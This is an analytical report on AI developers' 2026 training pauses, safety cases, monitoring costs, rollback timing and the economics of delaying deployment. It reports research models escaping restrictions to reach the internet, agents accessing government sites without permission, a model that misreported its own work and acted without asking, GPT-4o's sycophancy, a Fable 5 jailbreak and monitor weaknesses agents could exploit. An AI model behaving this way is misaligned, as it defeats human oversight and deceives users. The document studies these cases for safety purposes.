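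A second slowdown began on August 7, when OpenAI decided it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company planned to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI noted that Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so the company was acting on a worrying test result before the model had caused any known harm.

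Some of Astra's training and testing met the new requirements by August 18, but many jobs were still waiting to move to more secure computers. OpenAI first moved safety research and alignment research, which aims to get models to behave as their developers intend. This was sensible, because a pause that also stops safety research gives the developer less reason to feel safer when it ends.

OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. Meanwhile, it used smaller runs to see how models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the large run on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place. On September 1, it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

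Training at a small scale first is a kind of staged deployment within research, and it has a weakness similar to that of a small release. The larger run should produce a more capable model, which may get past a safeguard that the smaller models never did.

### The September pause and how it ended

On September 20, twenty-three days after the large run restarted, a research model got limited internet access through a gap in OpenAI's restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Nobody has reported serious damage, but the company had spent much of the summer trying to prevent this kind of access. The August requirements were evidently not strict enough, at least for this model.

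OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning on its most capable models and internal use of those models with tools. Associated Press (2026) also connects the pause to OpenAI's disclosure that agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without permission. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped and reached the live internet, partly by finding previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It resumed training and internal use on October 1, 11 days after the pause began.

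The exercise also helped people outside the company. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software uses. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in their source code in February without realising it was a security problem, but they hadn't released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them about the flaw.

OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding their activity from its monitors. This is encouraging about the monitoring, but it doesn't show how many flaws remain in the isolation. OpenAI could estimate that number by having two teams search independently. If one team found 10 flaws and the other found 8, including 4 of the first team's 10, the second team would have found about 40 percent of the total. That suggests 20 flaws, 6 of them found by neither team. This estimate would probably be too low,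 because both teams would tend to miss the flaws that are hard to find.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, during the pause, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October. The company said Astra wasn't one of the models whose training it had paused. OpenAI shelved it because of its behaviour in internal tests.

Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s report that the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to press ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, which makes an agent more useful but also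 more likely to look for a way around a restriction.

OpenAI gave up one release but kept much of the work behind it. It hopes to use the same base model, the network that pretraining produced, for more reinforcement learning and for future GPT-6 models. Customers could also keep using GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. OpenAI therefore lost fairly little by shelving the new model to avoid a known problem.

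Sam Altman described the decision to hold back the model as part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. He is probably right, since few customers want an agent that lies about its work. But that makes the decision weaker evidence of OpenAI's caution, because it would be harder to hold back a model that customers found excellent and that behaved dangerously only in rare circumstances.

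### Safety cases before training

The next day, OpenAI published guidelines for what a developer should show before and during frontier reinforcement learning. OpenAI wants this documentation to become a full safety case. Anyone who wanted to start a run would then have to explain why it is safe, and a lack of known problems wouldn't be enough.

The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a plan with three main parts. The first is alignment. Developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, penalise models that exploit the test, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. The automated graders shouldn't see a model's written reasoning, because the model could learn to write reasoning that scores well but hides its intentions. The second is containment, which developers should test by having versions of the model from the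 current run attack its restrictions. The third is monitoring that can alert a person and automatically pause a run before it causes harm, along with records that agents can't alter.

The guidelines also call for staff to record their dissent, for the research lead, head of safety and chief scientist to approve a run, and for the company to investigate incidents and disclose them afterwards.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why developers have to consider these protections together in a safety case. A model makes 10 million attempts at tasks during training and tries to escape in one of every 100,000, for a total of 100 escape attempts. If containment stops 99 percent of them, one succeeds on average. If monitoring then stops 95 percent of the successful ones in time, the expected number of uncontrolled escapes is 0.05, and the chance of at least one is about 5 percent.

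This assumes that monitoring works equally well against the attempts that beat containment. A model skilled enough to escape may also be better at avoiding the monitors. If the monitors stop only half of the escapes, the expected number of uncontrolled ones rises to 0.5, and the chance of at least one to about 39 percent. The concern is realistic, because a pilot review at OpenAI earlier in 2026 by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

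Mowshowitz thinks the full list would be far better than present practice, but doubts that it would be a real safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worries, among other things, that developers will list the dangers they know about and deal with each in turn, which does little to protect against dangers nobody thought of. He also wants the board and technical staff to be able to veto a run, so that no single level of management controls the decision.

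His most practical suggestion is to count an attempted escape as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. In the example above, the developer would then have 100 incidents to learn from during the run. If it counted only successful escapes, it would have about one, and might see none until a serious accident.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings new behaviour. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning. Under the wider review process OpenAI described in November, its internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about whether to advance a model, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee those decisions. Outsiders can't judge how demanding these reviews are unless OpenAI shows them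 the arguments and evidence.

Critics also object to the assumption that training should continue while a company reduces the number of incidents. Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that a developer should first be able to guarantee that training won't interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses, and that if this makes good training hard, that is the developer's problem. Mowshowitz would accept some interference if the company can easily pay for the damage and does, but not if the damage could be catastrophic. Heelan's rule is close to how people treat most companies, and it should probably apply to any training run whose worst outcome the developer can't confidently limit.

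### Anthropic's delays

In 2026, Anthropic delayed release, reinforcement learning and pretraining at different times. Between February and June, it withheld Claude Mythos from the wider public but could still use the model for research.

Anthropic's summer pause was closer to OpenAI's. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, Anthropic reported that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is where a model practises tasks during training. Pausing only the riskier ones let other training continue.

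By September, Anthropic's chief executive had decided that pausing after particular problems wasn't enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that risk prevention can catch up. He added that progress would still seem fast.

Anthropic then delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. According to WPXI, Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard of safety. Delaying pretraining postpones the creation of a more capable model, so unlike a pause after an incident, it can reduce a danger before it exists.

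Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller internal research projects. Over the preceding months, it had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models. It was moving more than 100 others. It also began to require computer clusters with tightly restricted access for its most sensitive models and was revising its training environments and pretraining data.

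Anthropic has also found and corrected more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. That total doesn't measure their severity, but it suggests that staff had plenty of useful security work to do. The company will delay pretraining further if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents these voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so the company could abandon them without breaking a promise.

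In the same essay, Amodei announced the pause in general release of new frontier models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes it as a hold on some newer models until Anthropic improves its classifiers, the filters that detect misuse. The two measures have different purposes. Better filters could make a finished model safe enough for customers, but they would do little to stop anyone from stealing the next model's weights.

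### What the pauses cost

OpenAI gives the clearest figure: it estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers. A developer that used all its computing to run models under this kind of monitoring, and couldn't buy more, would get about 17 percent less useful work done (1 − 1/1.2). If only a third of its computing originally went to such work, it would need about 7 percent more computing overall to do the same amount of work. OpenAI notes that the extra computing needed varies a great deal between kinds of training and testing.

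Simple detectors check every piece of text the model produces and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging concerning activity. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Up to an hour could therefore pass before the activity is paused, which is long enough for a fast agent to do considerable damage. This may be why the September guidelines call for monitors that can pause a run automatically.

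Neither company has given a total cost for its delays. OpenAI says the security work brought great cost and delays to frontier research, and Scripps News reports that Amodei called Anthropic's delays costly. In October, Amodei wrote that by holding back Mythos, Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches says that four-month delay received much less attention than the six-week one. The four-month delay probably cost Anthropic more revenue, since it had a model that customers wanted. But a delay in pretraining may slow research more, because staff can't experiment with a model that doesn't exist yet.

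In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks without progress would lose as much improvement as 12 weeks would have a year before. The real loss should be smaller because some research continues during a delay. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of such a lead, so his concern about authoritarian states doesn't rule out one delay of this length, though it would weigh against many such delays in a row.

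Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches takes an early rise of about 7 percent as a sign that investors didn't see the delay as a cost, but acknowledges that funds had to buy the shares that day because Anthropic was joining a major stock index. Investors could also have read about a delay in October. The rise is therefore weak evidence about what the delay will cost.

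### What outsiders could check

Tech Trenches makes the critics' case in detail. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see when it starts, and Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. Meanwhile, it kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading. The writer sees a pattern of the company issuing warnings around the same time as it launches products and raises money.

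The point about timing is the weakest part of this case, and the writer admits having no proof that anyone planned it. A company that releases models and raises money this often will nearly always have a release or funding round near an announcement. The product releases do show that Anthropic still had new products to sell during the slowdown, so the whole company wasn't standing still. They don't show that the pretraining delay is fake, because those models came from earlier training.

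The evidence that the delay happened is stronger. On October 26, Anthropic disclosed in its S-1, the document American companies file before selling shares to the public, that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". It gave protecting the weights from theft as a reason, and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Companies face legal penalties for misleading investors, and even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably moved something. But the disclosure doesn't establish the original schedule or require Anthropic to show that the extra security work succeeded.

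OpenAI has offered no comparable filing for its pauses, and the public often learned about them late.

| Decision | When it applied | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | After the July attack | August 18 |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest run | Until August 28 | Hold on August 18, restart on September 1 |
| OpenAI's September pause | September 20 to October 1 | Start within about a week, end on October 23 |
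| Anthropic's pretraining delay | November to January or later | October 26, in the S-1 |

OpenAI had already been training for 22 days when it announced that its September pause was over, so anyone who thought it had resumed too early could no longer object beforehand.

Outsiders can sometimes see the effects of a model's misbehaviour but can't trace the cause. Transluce, a research organisation, reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website, and that their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents. KTVU quotes Transluce as saying it couldn't confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. Identifying the source usually requires the developer's records.

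Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem. They are independent reviewers who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to them in September, OpenAI followed, and Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with them. For example, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. It estimated that progress had doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed around 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI.

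The public would have struggled to learn this any other way, and the finding supports Amodei's case for slowing down. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Mowshowitz objects that developers haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. METR's stay also ended before November, so it couldn't have observed whether Anthropic would otherwise have started pretraining that month.

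Confirming a pause should need less access than judging a model's safety. A developer could give an evaluator its training schedule and conditions for resuming in advance, and let the evaluator inspect records of the developer's computer use. The evaluator could then announce that no training run above an agreed size had started before a certain date, without revealing how the model works. It would also know if the developer had changed the conditions for resuming during the pause.

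Even then, the developer could resume against the evaluator's advice unless someone else had the power to stop it. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop ChatGPT's development until a third party approves OpenAI's guardrails. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on industry-wide rules. Mowshowitz is unsure whether the lawsuit has merit.

For now, outside reviewers can find problems without having a say over when work resumes. On October 22, METR and Redwood reported finding several weaknesses during their pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. The company had resumed training its most capable models three weeks before the report.

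## What can be taken back after a deployment goes wrong?

A developer can usually switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but that doesn't undo what the model has already done. If a criminal used the model to steal a company's customer records, the criminal still has them after the model goes offline. Reversibility is how fully and quickly people can undo a decision and its effects, and how much money or effort that takes. A release may be easy to reverse even when some of its effects are permanent.

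Whether harm can be reversed also depends on how people prepared for it. Suppose an AI agent deletes a hospital's appointment records. If the hospital made a backup the night before, its staff can restore nearly everything in a few hours. If the last backup is a month old, they have to reconstruct a month of appointments from emails and memory, and some patients will miss treatment. If there is no backup, the hospital may receive compensation, but it won't get its records back.

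### What each remedy leaves behind

A developer's mildest option is to restrict one function, for instance by blocking requests for attack code or removing an agent's access to email. Users can still use the rest of the model. But any attack code they saved before the change still works, and if someone has published it, people who never used the model can run it too.

Suspending access stops all further use, harmful or not. It doesn't remove the answers that customers have already copied, and a rival that saved millions of them can keep using them to train its own model. Rivals that moved up their own launches in response to the model may not slow down when it is withdrawn.

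Restoring an earlier version gives customers something to use in the meantime, but it reduces risk only if the earlier version is safer. Judging by OpenAI's tests, going back from GPT-6 Astra to its predecessor would raise the share of deceptive requests for cyberattack help that the model itself fails to refuse from 8.5% to 41%, though the older model would also be less skilled at carrying them out.

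Deleting the weights prevents the developer from running the model again and prevents anyone from stealing the weights later. It doesn't affect copies already stolen, and it destroys evidence that investigators may need. Moving the weights to an encrypted offline disk would usually be better, because it gives most of the same protection and keeps the evidence.

A small example from July 2025 shows the difference between fixing a model and undoing its effects. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, began posting antisemitic messages on the social network X after an update. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* reports that xAI took Grok offline, deleted some of the posts and changed the chatbot's instructions. These steps could prevent similar messages, but many people had already read the old ones, and anyone could have saved a copy.

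### The response has to be faster than the harm

Withdrawing a model prevents an irreversible harm only if the developer finishes in time:

detection time + decision time + shut-off time < time to irreversible harm.

Detection time and the time to irreversible harm both start when the dangerous activity begins. Detection time ends when a person or an automatic system recognises the problem. Decision time runs from then until someone with the necessary authority orders a response, and shut-off time runs from that order until the response has taken effect everywhere.

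OpenAI's August 2026 targets allow up to 30 minutes for an alert and, for the most serious alerts, another 30 for staff to rule out a real problem. An hour can therefore pass before the shut-off begins. The shut-off itself may take only 35 seconds, the time OpenAI staff reportedly need to stop a research model's output, so making it faster would hardly change the total.

The hour also starts only when the monitoring system flags the activity. OpenAI's detectors may flag an obvious break-in within seconds, but if they don't classify the activity as suspicious, the delay has no upper limit. In an hour, an agent could copy 45 gigabytes of files over an ordinary office connection of 100 megabits per second, which is more than enough for most companies' customer records.

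Some harms become irreversible much faster than others. An agent can delete records or send out private files within minutes. A newly published software flaw may take weeks to cause a serious break-in, and emotional dependence or the loss of a profession's skills may take years. The table gives the chance that a response comes in time, calculated as e^(−R/m), where R is the total response time and m is the average time to irreversible harm. This formula assumes that irreversible harm occurs at random with a constant hazard rate.

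| Average time to irreversible harm | Response takes 1 hour | Response takes 1 week | Response takes 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.2% | About 0% | About 0% |
| 4 weeks | 99.9% | 78% | About 0% |
| 2 years | Over 99.9% | 99% | 61% |

OpenAI's targets are therefore good enough for harms that take weeks, if the monitors notice them, but nearly useless for harms that take minutes. For those, the developer has to block the action automatically or require a person's approval before it happens. It could also pause first and investigate afterwards, which takes almost no decision time but interrupts legitimate work at every false alarm. If a system raised 20 false alarms a day and each took 30 minutes to clear, the developer would lose 10 hours of work a day across its training runs and tests. That may be acceptable for an agent with access to a power company's controls but excessive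 for one that formats spreadsheets.

Another way to satisfy the condition is to slow the harm down. If an agent's deletions take effect only after 24 hours, responding within an hour is usually enough to save the files, and the delay has little downside. No comparable delay is possible once private data has leaked.

Harms that develop slowly leave plenty of time to act, but people may not recognise them for a year or more. By then many users may depend on the model, which will make it harder for the developer to withdraw it.

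### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of what happened.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints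 about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first and paying users got it later on Tuesday.

The episode lasted about five days, and OpenAI succeeded in restoring an earlier model with more balanced replies. The rollback could not undo the conversations people had already had. If someone had quit a job or stopped taking medicine because ChatGPT encouraged it, the rollback came too late to prevent that decision. OpenAI itself linked this kind of behaviour to mental health risks and emotional over-reliance.

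Before the release, some expert testers had also warned OpenAI that the model felt slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, though none specifically covered sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Asking users whether they liked the model was a poor way to find the fault, because OpenAI had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers. OpenAI sided with the trial users and later called this the wrong decision. Taking the testers' doubts more seriously could have made the rollback unnecessary. The company has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when the evidence is only qualitative.

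### Users who wanted the old model back

A few months later, OpenAI tried to remove GPT-4o altogether when it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and many customers were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, in which a user said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that some customers cancelled their subscriptions.

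By Sunday, three days after GPT-5 launched, Sam Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back. He admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued it, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. On Tuesday he announced that all paying customers would get it as a standard option, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that he promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

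OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, 190 days after the first attempt. OpenAI (2026) had announced the date 15 days earlier, explaining that some customers had needed more time to move their work, including creative work, to other models. By then only 0.1 percent of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI still let business and education customers keep using it in their customised versions of ChatGPT until April 3 (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*), and software developers could still reach the model after it left the app.

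OpenAI was replacing an old product, not responding to a danger, so this case doesn't prove that customers would resist a withdrawal for safety. Many would probably accept one if the company explained a serious risk. But the risk with GPT-4o was partly that people became too attached to it, and the people most attached to a model are likely to object most to losing it. Sudden removal might also hurt them. Noticing emotional dependence early lets a developer reduce it gradually, before the only choices left are to prolong it or end it abruptly.

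### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later, it received a US government export control directive barring foreign nationals from accessing either model, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for everyone. The government hadn't asked for this, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

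According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the order. It was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The article also warned of disruption for companies that had built Fable 5 into their software, especially if that software automatically adopted the latest model. Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models remained available.

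The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same problems to other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws. All eight models it tested on writing the exploit code succeeded, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

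If those results are right, the suspension protected the public very little from this technique, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models it had used, so other researchers could check. The government could reasonably have worried that a jailbreak with minor results might produce serious ones within days. Because the model was only three days old, a short suspension while experts investigated would have been defensible. The actual order is harder to defend because, by Anthropic's account, the letter didn't give the details of the concern, and a developer can't quickly fix a problem that nobody has described to it.

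Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the controls ended on June 30 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the decision to Anthropic's security commitments. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and it promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, faster reports of jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

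Fable 5 returned on July 1 after 19 days, on somewhat tighter terms. The new filter blocked more harmless programming requests and passed them to Opus 4.8. For the first week, subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after that they had to buy credits. Alberto notes in *Fable is Back* that the original offer was two weeks without the 50 percent limit, and suspects that Anthropic was short of computing capacity. Access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services came later. Mythos 5 had returned to some American organisations after government approval on June 26, while other partners kept waiting.

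A frontier company can evidently shut off a popular model the same day it decides to. But Anthropic was obeying a legal order, so we can learn little from the case about how quickly a developer would act on its own doubts.

### Published weights can't be recalled

In July 2025, OpenAI was about to publish the weights of a model for anyone to download, its first such release in years. On July 12, Altman postponed it for the second time that summer. According to PhoneArena, he said OpenAI needed time to run "additional safety tests" and review high-risk areas, and that he didn't know how long this would take.

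The extra caution made sense because publishing weights is the clearest irreversible step in releasing a model. When OpenAI found the fault in GPT-4o, it could replace the model for every user within about a day. If it had published those weights, anyone who preferred the faulty version could have kept it. A developer can take down its download page, but the downloaded copies remain, so the shut-off time in the timing condition is effectively infinite. A criminal needs only one surviving copy. If 10,000 people download a model and each has a 99.9 percent chance of deleting it when asked, the chance that all of them delete it is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

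People can also alter published weights to remove the model's refusals. A developer therefore has to consider what the model could do without its safeguards, both at release and after others improve it with new tools and further training. A model that is harmless at release may be less so two years later, and the developer will have no way to withdraw it.

Keeping weights private also has drawbacks. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) points out that it delays only people who can't get a similar model another way. State agencies and well-funded criminals may steal one, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign alternative, while a volunteer who maintains important free software may have to wait. In Commey's baseline model, capable attackers find a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70. After one year, 61 percent of these attackers would have a substitute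 (1 − e^(−0.95)), compared with 50 percent of defenders. Publishing the weights at the start would therefore have given access to the 39 percent of these attackers and 50 percent of defenders who still had no substitute.

These rates are illustrative, and Commey doesn't conclude that publication is better. Less skilled criminals would rarely find a substitute by themselves, so they gain almost everything from publication. That counts against it, and so does its permanence. Giving defenders cheap access to a model on the developer's servers would often be better, because the developer could withdraw it if something went wrong. This wouldn't suit defenders who can't share their code with an AI company or whom the company refuses to serve.

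### Why a rollback plan may fail

Late detection is the most serious problem with going back to an earlier model, an option that reassures some developers and regulators. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to realise that its own agents were probably responsible, and even a perfect shut-off procedure would have been useless during that time. It would be worse if a model copied its weights to an outside computer before anyone noticed, because the developer could then withdraw the original and leave the dangerous copy running.

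Commercial pressure can also slow the decision. Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and charge for it by usage, mainly because it was short of computing capacity. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, Willison (2026) thinks competition from GPT-5.6 Sol made this plan untenable. From July 20, Anthropic instead included the model in its more expensive plans. That decision was about pricing, and a company would presumably accept larger losses to prevent a disaster. But early evidence of danger is often ambiguous, and executives who fear losing their best customers have a reason to wait for more testing.

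The rollback procedure may also not work the first time. OpenAI needed about a day to replace an update that was less than a week old. After several months, the old version may no longer work with the company's newer software, and the computers that ran it may be busy with something else. If a rollback depends on six independent steps and each has a 95 percent chance of working, the chance that all six work is about 74 percent (0.95^6). A company that practiced the rollback would find out which step fails while there is still time to fix it.

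### What a developer should rehearse

A useful drill would start without warning, preferably at night on a weekend. A test agent would simulate copying customer files to an outside server, and an observer would record how long the company takes to notice, order a shut-off and confirm that every copy of the agent has stopped. Timing should start with the agent's first forbidden action, because starting at the first alert would leave out the time before detection, which is the hardest to control.

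The plan behind the drill should name the people who can suspend a model at any hour without asking whoever is responsible for its revenue. They need separate controls for individual functions, tools and customer groups, so that they can restrict part of the service without cutting off everyone. The company also needs a tested earlier version with enough computers to run it, a safe way to stop agents mid-task, and a list of outside organisations to warn. A hospital that uses the model should know in advance which system it will switch to.

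People decide faster if they have agreed beforehand on what counts as serious. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks based on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. If weaker models can do the same things, Amazon's technique would score low on added ability, and a better filter would probably be enough. Anthropic promises to start adding preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity.

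The plan also has to cover repairs. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks, and such records could also help it find people who have already been harmed. They would be of little help with a harm that takes a year to appear, but keeping everyone's conversations for years would create a serious privacy risk. Finally, the company should write down the conditions for the model's return before anyone is losing money from its absence.

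The speeds in this table come from the GPT-4o and Fable 5 cases where those provide one, and are otherwise rough estimates.

| Action | What it can undo | How fast | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the model's instructions | Some bad behaviour in new conversations | Hours | Little, but the underlying fault remains |
| Block a function with a new filter | Further misuse of that function | Up to 18 days for Fable 5 | The filter also blocks legitimate work |
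| Suspend access | All further use through the developer's servers | The same day for Fable 5 | Customers lose the model's benefits and may have to rebuild their software |
| Restore an earlier version | Faults that the newer version introduced | About 24 hours for GPT-4o | Users lose the improvements, and old faults return |
| Repair systems and compensate victims | Financial losses and damage to data with backups | Days to months | The full cost of the damage |
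| Delete private weights | The developer's ability to run that model | Hours to days, if staff can find every backup | The developer loses the model and evidence about it |
| Take down published weights | Almost nothing once people have copied them | Never complete | Legitimate users lose the official source, while criminals keep their copies |

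## When is it better to wait and learn than to deploy and correct?

If a developer might be unable to withdraw a harmful model in time, it can delay release to learn more first. Whether the delay justifies the lost benefits depends on what the developer would learn by waiting and how much harm it could undo later. Economists worked out the basic answer in the 1970s while studying the development of natural areas.

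In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied projects that nobody can undo. A government that leaves a valley alone this year can still build a dam there if it later learns that few people value the valley, but if it floods the valley first, it can't restore it after learning how much people valued it. Leaving the valley alone therefore has option value, the extra value of keeping later choices open while information arrives. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

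When an action is irreversible and more information is coming, going ahead is justified only if the expected benefit exceeds what the decision-maker would gain by choosing later. Arrow and Fisher concluded that a good policy will generally restrict such actions to some extent.

### An example with two periods

Suppose an AI system gives its users 10 units of benefit in each of two periods. There is a 20 percent chance that it has a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to corrupt records that other systems then copy. A flawed system does 20 units of harm to the public in its first period of use and 80 more in the second if it stays in use.

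If the developer deploys the system irrevocably, the benefits are 20 and the expected harm is 0.2 × (20 + 80) = 20, so deployment is worth 0.

If the developer waits one period and its tests are certain to reveal any flaw, it gives up the first 10 and deploys only a safe system. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.

The developer could also deploy immediately and try to withdraw the system after the first period if it proves harmful. Let r be the chance that the withdrawal succeeds.

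- The first period is worth 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6.
- In the second period, a safe system adds 0.8 × 10 = 8.
- A flawed system that stays in use is worth 10 − 80 = −70, which happens with probability 0.2 × (1 − r).

The total is 6 + 8 − 14 × (1 − r) = 14r. Deploying immediately beats waiting only if 14r is more than 8, that is, if r is more than about 0.57.

A positive expected benefit isn't enough to justify irrevocable deployment, because waiting may be worth more. In this example, if use were worth 12 a period, irrevocable deployment would be worth 24 − 20 = 4, but waiting would be worth 9.6. Irrevocable deployment becomes the better choice only when use is worth more than 16.7 a period.

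The value of r has to include the chance of noticing the harm. If the developer notices 70 percent of such flaws in time and its rollback procedure works 74 percent of the time, r is about 0.52, so the developer should wait. Even perfect withdrawal can't undo harm from the first period. If that harm were more than 50 instead of 20, waiting would be better at any value of r.

Rare but severe harms increase the value of waiting. With a 10 percent chance of a harm of 200, the expected harm is still 20 and irrevocable deployment is still worth 0, but waiting is now worth 9. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, proves a similar result for companies deciding whether to adopt AI. If the average outlook stays the same, greater uncertainty about future AI makes waiting or running a pilot more valuable but doesn't change the value of committing immediately.

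### When time brings the information

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy, which can switch sector by sector to a technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, some sectors that use it can't switch back, and they suffer damage in proportion to its capabilities. Society learns about the danger as time passes, because each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, regardless of how many sectors have switched.

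A sector should switch to the new technology when its immediate gain exceeds its expected loss. That loss depends on how likely a disaster is to strike soon, how likely the sector is to be stuck with the technology, and how much harm being stuck would do. At first, only the sectors with the least to lose should switch. Others should follow as years pass without a disaster, so adoption should be gradual and typically speed up later.

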